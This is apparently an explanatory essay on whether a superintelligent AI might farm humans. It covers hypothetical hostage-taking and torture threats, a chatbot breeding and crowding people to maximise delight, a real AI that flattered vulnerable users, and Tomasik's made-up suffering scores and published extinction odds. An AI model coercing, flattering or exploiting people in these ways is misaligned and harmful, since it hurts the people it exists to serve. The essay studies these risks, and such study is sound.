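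The same concern would make people useful as hostages. An AI could threaten to torture them unless the other agent gave it something, and might carry out the threat to make later ones believable. Baumann would classify this as an agential s-risk, because the AI would cause the suffering on purpose. Factory farming is therefore not a precedent for it, since the suffering on farms is a by-product. In either case the AI might not need to keep many people alive. It could store frozen embryos or detailed brain scans and revive people only when another agent made an offer. Nobody knows whether such agents exist, so it is hard to say how likely this is.

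### Goals that refer to people

All the uses for humans described so far end once the AI finds a better tool. An AI whose goal is about people can't replace them so easily. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this kind of goal with Mink, an invented chatbot whose goal is to have delighted users.

Something a little like this has already happened. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page on the book's website, describes a real AI that seems to have picked up a basic drive to flatter users, even those at risk of psychosis. The page attributes this kind of problem partly to ambiguous training data. An AI that learns from people's approval can learn to be helpful or to do whatever makes people say it is helpful, and both fit the data equally well.

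Suppose a superintelligent Mink wanted as many delighted users as possible. It would need to keep people alive and would want more of them. It could select parents who were easily delighted, as breeders selected the chickens that grew fastest. This would change other traits too. Breeding for fast growth left broilers lame and their parents hungry. Mink's users might lose their curiosity or their memory, and Mink would have no reason to prevent this as long as they stayed delighted. It would also have the same reason to crowd people that egg farmers have to crowd hens. If two people sharing a small room were each a little less delighted than one person alone, their combined delight would still be greater.

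Unlike a chicken farm, which can get eggs from miserable hens, Mink's farm could not get true delight from users while they were miserable. If Mink wanted real, lasting delight, its users would feel good nearly all the time. As with the pig modified to feel no pain, whether these would be good lives depends on whether anything besides feelings matters.

The outcome could be much worse if Mink wanted only the signs of delight, such as smiles or messages of thanks. People can produce these out of fear, and Mink would lose nothing if they spent the rest of their time in pain. But if Mink cared only about the messages, a simple program could write them with fewer resources than a person would need. Mowshowitz argues more generally that if people satisfy some desire of an AI's, the AI can probably design something that satisfies it better.

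Mink would therefore farm miserable people only if its goal were specific enough to require real humans but loose enough to ignore how they feel. Receiving thanks from living humans is one such goal. Few goals meet both conditions, but developers train AI on human writing and human approval, which makes goals that involve people more likely than if goals were chosen at random.

Tomasik raises a similar worry about AI values that are almost right. He thinks the danger may be greatest when designers have given an AI goals close to human values but can no longer correct it. In his example, an AI sets out to create a huge number of happy simulated people but leaves out details to save computing power, and the simulated people go mad. An AI with a goal far from anything human, such as making paperclips, has almost no chance of creating suffering humans by accident. An AI that people control is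 also fairly safe, because they can notice a problem and fix it.

Of all the reasons an AI might have for keeping people, a goal of this kind seems the most likely to lead to something like a factory farm. It gives the AI a reason to breed people, and that reason would remain even after better robots became available. The AI would value something about people, as a chicken farmer values something about chickens, so it would not be indifferent to them in the everyday sense.

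### Whether human control would mean less suffering

Even if an AI had no use for humans, suffering might not end with them, because their replacements could be sentient. Tomasik has compared how much suffering might result from a rogue AI and from a "human-inspired" AI that pursued human values. He gave each source of suffering a score in arbitrary units, with negative numbers for suffering, and he calls the scores "made-up":

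| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Robot workers and parts of programs that can suffer | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | no score |
| Wild animals, real or simulated | no score | −3.2 |
| Simulations that people value, such as violent games | no score | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | no score | −15 |
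| Creating more universe, if physics allows it | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | no score | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228 |

In this comparison, human empathy makes experiments less cruel, but humans are more likely than a rogue AI to want enormous numbers of simulated minds. The totals are too close to support a conclusion, and they depend heavily on the most speculative scores. Without the last two sources, the rogue AI's total is −110 and the human-inspired AI's is −208. A rogue AI that wanted to minimize something, such as cancer, might shrink the universe rather than expand it. Tomasik suggests this could change its score of −100 to +50, for a total of −60.

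The scores count only suffering, so they don't show which future would be better overall. A human-inspired AI would presumably also create a great many happy lives, which most people would count in its favor. What matters more for the factory farming precedent is that Tomasik, who worries about suffering more than almost anyone, gives no separate score to humans kept as workers. Digital minds experience almost all the suffering in his rogue AI's future.

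### Published probabilities

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". They give no number there, but according to the semi-outsider review, they have put the chance of extinction from superintelligence at over 90% in podcasts. If so, they give human survival of any kind less than a 10% chance. That includes survival in freedom, so the chance they give to humans being farmed must be lower still.

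Other writers consider human survival more likely. Mowshowitz would add "probably" to the book's title, and the semi-outsider reviewer puts the risk from superintelligence at about one in five. But a lower chance of extinction doesn't necessarily make the farming of humans more likely, since most of the added chance of survival could come from outcomes in which people stay in control. None of these writers gives a separate probability for an AI keeping people in misery because they are useful.
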